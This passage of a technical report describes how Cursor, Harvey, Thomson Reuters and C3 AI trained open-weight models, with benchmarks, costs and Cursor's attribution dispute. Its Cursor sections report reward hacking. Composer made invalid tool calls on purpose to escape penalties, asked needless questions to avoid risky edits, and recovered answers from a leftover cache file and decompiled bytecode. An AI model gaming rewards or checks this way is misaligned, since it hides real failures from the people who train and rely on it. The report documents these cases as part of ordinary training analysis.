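| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 103 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9% | 65 | – |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose K2.5 for its generally strong results and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The closed models have no loss figure, presumably because their APIs do not return probabilities for text customers supply.

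Cursor deliberately ignored tests of how well each model already worked as a coding agent. It had found such scores less useful for predicting the final result, because reinforcement learning can drastically change these skills. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, GLM-5 scored 59.6 in Cursor's harness before any further training, and K2.5 scored 47.3.

There were few American alternatives to Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* notes that Google's largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates only 5.1 billion per token, and Meta had indefinitely delayed its largest Llama 4 model. The article also says OpenAI's open models are prone to forgetting under heavy reinforcement learning, but gives no measurements.

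### Continued pre-training

Cursor trained K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code, in three phases. The first phase used most of the computation and trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with large codebases. The last phase was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on particular coding tasks. Cassano called the amount of training almost pre-training scale. He said it taught the model about code libraries and common patterns, but not how to tell correct code from incorrect code, which was left to reinforcement learning.

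To test whether continued pre-training improves the results of reinforcement learning, Cursor trained three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The copies received different amounts of continued pre-training, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, followed by the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. This suggests the direction of the effect, but three copies of one small model are not enough to estimate its size in a model more than 30 times as large. The experiment also does not show whether longer reinforcement learning would have closed the gap.

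At this stage, Cursor added layers to the model that predict several tokens ahead. The main model then checks these predictions together, which makes it faster to run. Cursor trained the added layers to match the main model's full distribution over possible next tokens.

### Reinforcement learning in the product's own harness

Composer 2 then attempted a large set of coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Each session ran on a virtual machine with files, a terminal and a browser, and a copy of Cursor's production software provided the same tools that users have. Cursor built a platform for this that can run hundreds of thousands of these machines in each cluster. Cassano said that realism matters because a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then try tricks that it would not use in the real product.

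The updates used policy gradients, with several attempts at each task, and changed all the model's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. Cursor changed standard GRPO by not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all solve a task, but one earns a reward of 0.99 instead of 1.00 because its style is slightly worse. Standard GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it alone had failed. Without the division, its advantage is −0.0075.

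Cursor also rewarded good communication and coding style, and penalised specific faults such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It sometimes added rewards during training to correct new habits. At one point, for example, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments. Another penalty discouraged unnecessary work:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 0.83 for the first unit of work and 0.10 for the hundredth. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly but can still think longer about hard ones.

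Long tasks can exceed the 200,000 tokens that Composer can read at once. Harnesses usually handle this by asking a model for a summary and continuing from it. Cursor made these summaries part of the rollout, so the final reward applies to them too. A summary that leaves out something important makes failure more likely, and training then makes similar summaries less likely. According to VentureBeat, Cursor reports half as many errors from lost context as with carefully written summary prompts, using a fifth of the tokens.

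Composer 2's average performance rose during reinforcement learning, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, which would raise only the average. Because both rose, Cursor concludes that the model also learned to solve new problems.

### Keeping long rollouts on-policy

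An update took roughly five to fifteen minutes, according to Dzhulgakov. Cursor sampled and trained at the same time because alternating between the two would have left about half the chips idle. As a result, the model could change several times before a long rollout finished.

To limit the mismatch, the servers switched to new weights in the middle of a rollout. One version might generate the first hundred tool calls and a later version the next hundred. The later tokens are then closer to on-policy than if the old version had generated the whole rollout.

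This works only if new weights arrive quickly, and a full copy of the model is about a terabyte. Few of the stored numbers change much in each step, so Cursor sent only the compressed differences, which came to a few gigabytes. The servers usually received them in under a minute and paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. The servers could therefore be far from the trainer, and Cursor used clusters in the United States and Europe. Cursor also borrowed some of the chips that served Composer 1.5 when few people were using that model.

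Cursor ran the training and Fireworks ran the sampling, so rounding differences could lead the two programs to pick different experts from the 384 in each layer. The trainer would then adjust an expert that had not helped produce the token. To prevent this, Fireworks' servers returned the experts they had used for every token in every layer, and the trainer used the same ones, a method called router replay. Cursor made an exception for experts that were implausible by its own calculation, which further reduced the largest disagreements.

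Other details of the arithmetic mattered almost as much. Cursor used a four-bit number format in the trainer's forward calculations to match the sampling servers, but had to modify the format because the original made training diverge. A faster, less exact form of division in these calculations made training collapse after about a hundred steps. A customer who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service could not find or fix such a problem.

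### How well Composer 2 did

The report compares Composer 2 with its predecessors, its base model and the leading closed models of March 2026. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, built from its engineers' real coding sessions. The other two benchmarks are public. Where a cell has two scores, the first comes from Cursor's harness and the second from the model's developer, except that for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench the first is the official leaderboard score with Claude Code.

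| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench (Cursor's own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 36.0 |
| Composer 1 | 40.0 | 56.9 | 38.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 47.9 | 65.9 | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 / 77.3 | 74.8 / – | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 76.8 / – | 63.9 |

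Composer 2 came second to GPT-5.4 on CursorBench. It was competitive on the public tests but not ahead. Using OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4 widens the gap on Terminal-Bench to more than 13 points.

Cursor argues that its test is closer to real work. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter. The tasks also come from private sessions, so other developers are unlikely to have trained on them. But Composer, unlike its rivals, was trained extensively with Cursor's tools. The scores are therefore good evidence of how the models perform inside Cursor, but weaker evidence of general coding ability.

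The same caution applies to the improvement over K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, training raised the score by 8.6 points when both models ran in Cursor's harness, but Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points above the result Moonshot obtained for K2.5 in its own set-up. Much of what Composer 2 learned for this test may therefore have been how to work in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and 10.9 points over Moonshot's result, which suggests a broader improvement on terminal tasks.

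### Learning from users

Simulated sessions leave out the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use, which it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users, and its software records how they respond.
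2. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. The training software calculates a change to all the weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, to look for serious regressions.
5. If the version passes, it goes to users, and the next cycle collects data from it.

The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that the rewards are still noisy and that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

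They report the effect on Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The improvements in quality are small. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how reliable these improvements are.

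Real-time RL also cannot replace simulation. In simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times and the attempts can be compared, whereas a user's request produces only one attempt. Each update therefore needs a very large batch, and training chips sit idle while it accumulates. The model must also be good already, because people will not use a bad one long enough to provide the feedback.

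Composer learned two ways to earn better rewards without doing better work. One relied on Cursor's original practice of discarding sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to avoid a negative reward by deliberately making an invalid call. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded session carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

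The second problem was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary questions. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code complain, but Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching this one.

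### Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 starts from the same K2.5 checkpoint and mostly follows the same recipe. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes.

The first deals with a weakness of rewards that arrive only at the end. If the model calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of good calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor now inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the model would have responded with it. For that turn only, training moves the probabilities of the model without the hint (the student) towards those of the same model with the hint (the teacher).

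If the model gave the wrong tool a probability of 0.60 and the hint lowers this to 0.05, the formula for on-policy distillation gives that token an advantage of log(0.05 / 0.60), or about −2.48, however well the rest of the session went. This method is a form of the self-distillation that *Denser ≠ Better* associates with greater forgetting. Cursor limits it to selected turns and keeps the ordinary reward for the whole rollout, but has not published a comparison of training with and without it.

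The second change was to train on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The model had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor needed harder ones. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's original tests pass. Composer also found ways around some of these tasks. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface.

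Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Composer 2.5 in Cursor's harness a score of 63 on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 67 and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 65, both at very high reasoning settings. Composer cost much less, averaging $0.44 per task even in its faster, more expensive mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7. On CursorBench, Composer scored 63.2%, behind both rivals at their highest settings but ahead of both at their default settings.

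Most of the computation behind these models was Cursor's own. Dataconomy reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, wrote in March that only about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by DataCamp, an online training company, that about 85% of the compute came after the base model. If both figures are right and count the base model's compute in the same way, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model for Composer 2 and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

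With Olmo 3, by contrast, everything after the base model took nine of 56 days. The more training a downstream developer does itself, the smaller the compute it saves as a share of the total, although the amount saved stays the same. Moonshot's contribution was large in absolute terms. It made K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*. That stage alone took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token. It is unclear whether Robinson's figure of a quarter also includes the original training of Kimi K2.

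### The attribution dispute

When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not say that the model came from Moonshot. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer called Fynn intercepted the messages the editor sent to Cursor's servers and found that the model's internal name began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Robinson confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

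The omission was embarrassing and potentially a breach of the licence. K2.5 comes with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, plus one condition. If a commercial product uses the model or a derivative of it and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface", though no payment is required. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot introduced this kind of clause with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Composer 2 is plainly a derivative, and Cursor, which was valued at $29.3 billion, very probably passed the revenue threshold.

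deepakness, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, recounts that several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had never approached them for a licence. They later deleted the posts. On 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and stated that it used K2.5 through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor likewise said that its licence came through Fireworks.

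The terms of that partnership are not public. They may have replaced the display requirement, in which case Cursor broke no rule by leaving out the name. If the public licence still applied, a mention in a blog post would not have been enough, because the clause applies to the product's interface. The deleted posts do not show which terms applied, since employees might not have known about an agreement with Fireworks. Cursor promised to name its base models in future, and did so for Composer 2.5.

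### What needed the weights

The technical report describes Cursor running its own trainer, with code written for its own chips, and using Fireworks for sampling. Cursor must therefore have had K2.5's weights on its own training cluster, whatever the contract's terms. Moonshot's statement could suggest instead that Cursor only rented access to the model, a service Fireworks does sell. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K2.5 is Live on Fireworks* offers training of all the model's weights through the same kind of calls as Tinker.

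| Step | What text-only access would have allowed | What the rest required |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base | The tests of knowledge and state tracking | Probabilities for supplied text |
| Building the harness, tasks and CursorBench | All of it | – |
| Continued pre-training | Preparing the data | Weight updates on a very large body of text |
| Extra layers for faster output | Nothing | Changes to the architecture and full token distributions |
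| Reinforcement learning | Running and scoring attempts | Sampling from current weights, token probabilities and weight updates |
| Router replay and matching arithmetic | Nothing | Data from inside the sampler and control of the trainer |
| Real-time RL | Collecting users' responses | Frequent weight updates and control over which version users receive |
| Textual feedback | Writing the hints | Token probabilities with and without the hint, and weight updates |

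A training interface such as Fireworks' could handle the ordinary reinforcement learning and probably the textual feedback. It would also work for real-time RL if the operator let customers deploy new versions quickly. Customers could add layers or change the number format only if the operator offered those options. So Cursor needed control over the updates for nearly everything that improved the model, and its own copy of the weights mainly for speed and numerical accuracy. It still left sampling to Fireworks, because Cassano said its engineers' time was better spent on training.

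It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from weight access, because access alone did not improve the model. Anyone could download K2.5, but without further training it scored 36.0 on CursorBench in Cursor's harness, lower than Composer 1. Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than K2.5, and that gain depended on Cursor's data, its simulated sessions and three times the compute of the base, as well as on weight updates. Fireworks AI says that most of the gains came from post-training, in which it includes continued pre-training, but it sells the infrastructure for this and gives no breakdown. Cursor has not published a version of Composer 2 trained with only one of the two stages, or one trained in someone else's harness.

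Earlier versions give a rough idea of how much compute contributed to the gains. Composer 1.5 used a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning, according to Digital Applied, and scored 6.2 points higher on CursorBench than Composer 1. Composer 2, which was built on K2.5 with continued pre-training and more reinforcement learning, scored 17.1 points higher than Composer 1.5. More reinforcement learning alone probably does not explain a gain that large, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of the continued pre-training.

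Cursor could have offered its users a slightly better model without access to weights. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on CursorBench, 2.6 points more than Composer 2, with no special training in Cursor's harness. But by training its own model, Cursor got one that was almost as good for its own product at a much lower cost per task, and it no longer depended entirely on competitors' models.

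## Legal and business models built on open weights: Harvey, Thomson Reuters and C3 AI

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and the Reuters news agency, have trained open-weight models for legal work. A legal memo can't be checked by running tests, as Cursor does for much of Composer's code. Two good lawyers may disagree about it, and a mistake may not come to light for years. C3 AI, a business software company, trained an open-weight model mainly for code, but in a private system that public models contain almost no information about.

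### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a model that the company built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and released in August 2026. Harvey trained it with Fireworks, which also ran the sampling for Composer. Each training task imitates an assignment from a law-firm partner. The model gets a request of about 50 words and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant. It searches the files, reads what it needs, then drafts and saves a document, which can take more than 1,000 turns.

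Another open-weight model, Kimi 2.6, then grades the document against an expert rubric of about 50 pass-or-fail points, such as facts, citations and recommendations. The reward combines the share of points passed, the number of underlying legal issues solved and a bonus for a perfect score. Harvey tried stronger, more expensive judge models but found that Kimi 2.6 best balanced quality and efficiency.

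The updates use group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which differs from GRPO mainly in how it corrects for old rollouts. GSPO gives the whole rollout one importance weight, averaged over its length:

s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

Here π is the current model, π_old is the version that produced rollout y, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. In the earlier example, a 1% increase per turn compounded to a weight of about 12 over 249 turns. If each turn counts as one token, the weight with this average would be 1.01.

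Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies tiny differences between grades. This is riskier when the judge is a language model, because those differences may be the judge's errors. Harvey kept the division, which Cursor had stopped using, but has the judge regrade groups whose grades are nearly tied.

Harvey trained a LoRA adapter covering the whole network on about 1,750 tasks, none of which used customer data. The work occupied about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. Fireworks and Harvey report these results:

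| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), tasks with every point passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks with every point passed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions | 36.0% | 36.8% |

LAB is Harvey's own benchmark, and its all-pass rate exaggerates small improvements. If a model passes each of 50 points independently with probability p, it passes all of them with probability p^50. Raising p from about 95.6% to 96.8% would then produce Tenet's gain. Failures aren't independent in practice, because they cluster in hard tasks, but the example shows how a modest improvement can almost double the number of finished documents. A lawyer who has to check every document anyway gains less from this than one who can send the perfect ones straight out.

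The gain on LAB Contracts is one task out of 50. On APEX Agents, more than half of the 15.2-point gain in the published scores came from Harvey's harness. Untrained K3 scored 67.5% in that harness, so training added 6.5 points. Redline Bench is better evidence that the training carried over to new tasks, since Tenet ran in the benchmark's standard harness and had not been trained on its tasks. Scores on tests of legal knowledge held steady.

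In a separate experiment on reviewing a company's documents before a merger, Harvey measured the effect of a new harness and then of training. No existing combination of model and harness passed more than 43.8% of rubric points. GLM-5.2 passed 46.1% in the new harness, which let it hand parts of the reading to sub-agents, and 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning on its own most thorough attempts. Before training, the model delegated too little even though it had the tools, and training largely fixed that.

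### What restored Harvey's margin

*AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so Harvey's direct costs rose from about $50 to $150 for every $100 that customers paid. Customers were using its agents much more after an update in March, and OpenAI and Anthropic charge for usage on top of their subscription fees. Harvey says its token use rose twentyfold in 2026.

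The margin became positive again after Harvey launched Tenet and made what Constantin calls "other changes to how it uses AI". With the same revenue, that required Harvey to cut direct costs by at least a third.

Training did not make the model cheaper to run, as Fireworks gives a cost of $5.92 per LAB task for Tenet and $5.62 for untrained K3. Any saving per task therefore came from replacing closed models with an open one whose tokens cost less, which Harvey could have done without training. Training did reduce the cost of each fully correct document, from about $52 with K3 to $30 with Tenet, calculated by dividing the cost per task by the all-pass rate.

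Longer reasoning often raises scores, so a reward for quality alone would probably have made the model more expensive. Harvey kept the cost flat with a reward that favoured shorter attempts among those of similar quality.

Training may also have helped the margin indirectly, if customers would have rejected the untrained model. Harvey has not said how much of its traffic Tenet handles, and the other changes could include sending simple requests to cheaper models. The timing fits the claim that open weights restored the margin, but the published figures do not show how much of the recovery was due to Tenet.

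### Why Thomson Reuters moved beyond LoRA

Lorica (2026), who interviewed Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the company began with commercial models and simple LoRA tuning. The models got better at the tasks the company trained them on and worse at others. A LoRA adapter is active whatever the user asks, so one trained on contracts also changes how the model answers questions about other subjects.

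Such tuning often weakens a basic ability first. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which found that the main loss is in following instructions. The model retains its earlier knowledge, but this loss is a serious fault in legal work, where a document has to follow a set format and house style and suit the jurisdiction.

The company's technical report, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, gives a more favourable account of LoRA. When the team used it for continued pre-training, the model forgot less but also learned less about the law. After post-training, it was no better at legal or general tasks than a model without continued pre-training.

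The two accounts are compatible if the damage comes mainly from the data and the training method, and LoRA only limits how much training can change the model. Tenet, which was also trained with LoRA, supports this reading. It learned from its own attempts, which tends to cause less forgetting, and it kept its legal knowledge.

Thomson Reuters wanted something that Harvey did not attempt with Tenet, which was to teach the model the contents of a private archive. Its training, which updates all the weights, has five stages:

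1. **Changing values.** A joint laboratory with Imperial College London edited Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B so that it answers politically contested questions according to a public set of principles, then trained it on preferred answers. The result is called Snowdon.
2. **Continued pre-training.** Snowdon trained on 200 billion tokens, which the team selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third were company documents, a third were rewritten versions of them and a third were general text to limit forgetting. One rewrite turned a dense court opinion into a lesson with questions and answers.
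3. **Merging.** The team averaged the new weights with those from before stage 2.
4. **Preference training.** Two rounds of DPO restored general skills and prepared the model for research with tools.
5. **Reinforcement learning.** One round covered short tasks and a second covered complete research sessions, both with GSPO.

Chen and colleagues left out a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because it made the model forget quickly, even with varied data.

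Merging solved the problem that LoRA had not. Each merged weight is a blend of its values before and after continued pre-training:

W = α · W_after + (1 − α) · W_before

If a weight moved from 0.50 to 0.60 and α is 0.3, the merged value is 0.53. The team tried four learning rates and between 20 and 200 billion tokens. Training hard and then keeping only a modest share of the change gave the best results, beating gentler training on both legal and general tests. The method requires the weights from before and after training, and the training must update every weight. An ordinary fine-tuning service does not offer this.

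### How much Thomson improved

Chen and colleagues compared the finished model with its base and with newer open models that Thomson Reuters had not trained, running all of them in the same harness.

| Test | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| LAB | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
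| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 69.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 50.4 | 72.7 |
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 75.7 |

The LAB scores are far above Harvey's all-pass rates, so they presumably count individual rubric points.

Political neutrality accounts for about a third of the rise in the overall average, and long documents for another sixth. Snowdon had most of the long-document gain before any training on legal text, scoring 74.6. This suggests that the gain reflects a problem with how the base model ran on this test more than a skill that Thomson Reuters taught it. The LAB gain looks more credible, because Snowdon scored only 56.3 and the later stages added 29.4 points. But that low score also suggests that changing the model's values had considerably weakened its agentic skill.

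Chen and colleagues say that only coding showed mild forgetting, although factuality and robustness also fell. Still, most general abilities remained, whereas the earlier LoRA models had failed to preserve them.

In a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its share of wins was 54 to 64% on legal questions and 43 to 59% on general ones. However, Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had the open web. The study compares products customers might buy, and a closed model with access to Westlaw might have done as well.

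### Turning expert judgement into a reward

Legal experts can apply different standards to the same work. Kardos-Nyheim cites a test in which three legal experts scored the same answers out of ten. Their scores differed by nearly two points on average, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model trained on such scores learns an average of several standards rather than any one lawyer's standard.

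Thomson Reuters had partner-level lawyers work full-time for months on rubrics for difficult research questions. It also hired lawyers fresh from commercial practice, because textbooks do not always cover what clients care about. For example, an indemnity clause matters in most commercial contracts but rarely in a non-disclosure agreement. A model that flags the clause as urgent in both wastes the lawyer's time, even though the legal issue is real. When graders disagreed, the company first looked for a fault in the task description.

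During training, a language model applies the experts' criteria. For everyday legal requests, it scores each answer from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, and the software takes the geometric mean of the scores. An answer with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 has an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3, so good writing compensates less for a serious weakness. Ordinary programs check whatever they can, such as whether citations are valid and correctly formatted.

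Since every comparison within a group depends on the judge, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in its scores was noise. They had it score the same answers several times and calculated:

SNR² = (variance between attempts / variance between repeat scores of one attempt) − 1

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If scores vary by 0.05 between attempts and by 0.04 when the judge repeats itself, the SNR is 0.5, and the model would learn mostly from noise. The team rejected judges with low ratios before using computing power on them, and found that the ratio helped predict which rewards would improve in training.

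A consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always scores longer answers higher would have a high SNR, so lawyers have to check that its preferences match theirs. Harvey's LAB results carry a similar risk, because Tenet was trained and tested with the same kind of grading. Its gain on Redline Bench, where another company's lawyers wrote the rubrics, makes it less likely that Tenet only learned to score well with one judge.

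The team used the archive as a different substitute for automatic checks. For DPO, they generated questions that a particular document answers, then used the document as the answer key. The model being trained never saw the document, but a judge did and could reject convincing but wrong answers. This works for questions whose answers are already on record, but it helps less with advice on a new deal, where nobody has yet written the authoritative answer.

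### C3 AI and knowledge that no public model has

Programs for C3 AI's platform use the company's own Type System, which does not appear in public training data. The company first tried retrieval, which finds relevant documentation and adds it to the prompt. Lorica reports that this gave a pass rate of 11% on C3's internal coding test. Agents and tools brought frontier models to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

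The tools therefore recovered about 49 points without changing a model's weights. The 40% failure rate remained, as did the delay, which is awkward for a programmer waiting for each answer. Training can reduce the delay by putting knowledge into the weights, so the model has less to look up.

C3 now uses its own model, Narwhal, for coding on its platform, documentation, customer support and agent tools. Lorica gives no score or response time for Narwhal on the test used to evaluate the frontier models. The case shows why a company might want to train its own model, but not how much C3 gained by doing so.

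### What a project costs, and what has to be repeated

The last training run for Thomson took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. That was about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole effort, including staff, experts, outside companies and earlier experiments. The technical team had at most three dozen people and never used more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once. The team also started with advantages that can't be bought quickly, which Lorica lists as more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, decades of curated metadata and mature search products.

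Chen and colleagues say most of the money went into research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. This reuse matters because better base models keep appearing. Thomson Reuters has changed its base "many times", according to Kardos-Nyheim, and C3 has repeated its process over five generations of models. Harvey switched models even faster. Morano (2026) reports that Harvey tuned GLM-5.1 in June with the training company Applied Compute, raising the share of LAB rubric points passed from 85.3% to 91.3%. By August it was using Kimi K3 for Tenet and GLM-5.2 for other tools.

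A developer that moves to a new base can reuse its rubrics, practice tasks, documents and evaluations, but it has to redo the changes to the weights and cannot assume that the old learning rate or merging ratio will still work. Thomson took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5 to the finished models, though the team expects later rounds to be quicker. Chen and colleagues also suggest starting each new version from the company's own previous model. This would avoid repeating some of the work, but the company would miss whatever the new base had gained from fresh pre-training.

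### When a newer model catches up

The case against tuning is that a company may spend months on improvements that the next general model provides to everyone. This happened to Harvey, which scrapped an earlier fine-tuned legal model after general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic did better on its own BigLaw Bench, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*. Harvey then concentrated on combining outside models with legal tools and workflows. On this view, the harness and customer relationships last, while a specialised model loses its value quickly.

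Recent models have improved fast enough to make the concern serious. Blockchain News (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model on LAB in May 2026, with an all-pass rate of 7.1%. When Artificial Analysis later launched its own version of the test, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different harnesses and judges, but without training anything, Anthropic's customers got about the same proportional gain as Harvey did from two months of training.

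Newer open models can catch up too. Thomson scored 15.1 points higher on LAB than its base model, but only 1.1 points higher than GLM-5.2 and 2.0 higher than Kimi K3, neither of which had any training from Thomson Reuters. Using one of those models unmodified might have achieved nearly as much at no training cost. Owners of closed models can also specialise them. Artificial Analysis now lists an "Astra for Law 6.2", apparently a legal version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

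The strongest reply is that a company can train the newer base too. Tenet started from K3, already a strong model, and nearly doubled K3's all-pass rate. If training keeps improving each new base, the tuned model will stay ahead of the untuned one, but whether it also stays ahead of the best closed model depends on how quickly the company can repeat the work. Chen and colleagues estimate, using tests they chose themselves, that their training was worth up to seven months of progress at the leading AI companies. By that estimate, the advantage would last up to seven months unless the company trained again.

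A tuned model of lower quality can also be worth having if it costs less and does the work well enough. New releases do not always do better, either. On the leaderboard that Vals AI (2026) published on 19 November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 37th, completing 5.00% of LAB tasks at $19.37 each.

A series of results comparing one tuned model with each new closed model, on the same test with the same harness and judge, would settle the argument, but nobody seems to have published one. Tenet came second on LAB at its launch, and the testers have since moved to a new version of the benchmark whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

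### How many companies do this

*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of token traffic through Vercel, a service that connects applications to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures cover only Vercel's customers and include models used without modification.

Large companies seem more cautious. In an August interview for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said of open-weight models, "I don't see it at scale at this point." Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful". Even fewer companies train such models, and no survey appears to count these companies or record how many projects fail.

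Suppliers expect demand. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* counts more than 25 startups that offer reinforcement learning for specialised models, and cites reports of gains of 10 to 30 percentage points on narrow tasks. Those reports probably overstate the typical company's gains, because teams whose training failed have little reason to talk about it. Harvey's abandoned model is a rare public example of such a failure, and it became widely known only because the company later succeeded.

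Companies that train a model often use it for only part of their work. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, sends 80% of queries through its own models, according to Constantin. Hron of Thomson Reuters told Lorica that the company's Thomson model handles about 5 to 10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, its legal assistant, mainly reviewing large sets of documents. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones handle the rest. Anthropic said on a slide at an investor event that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks.

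## Adapting a closed model through its owner: OpenAI and Amazon Nova Forge

Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters trained models whose weights someone else had published. The owner of a closed model can offer some of the same training as a service and keep the weights. OpenAI has offered reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) this way since May 2025, but began closing its fine-tuning platform a year later. Microsoft still sells training on some of the same OpenAI models, and Amazon sells access to its own models at earlier stages of training.

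### How OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning works

The customer supplies tasks and a way to score the answers, and OpenAI does the rest. OpenAI's guide describes the process:

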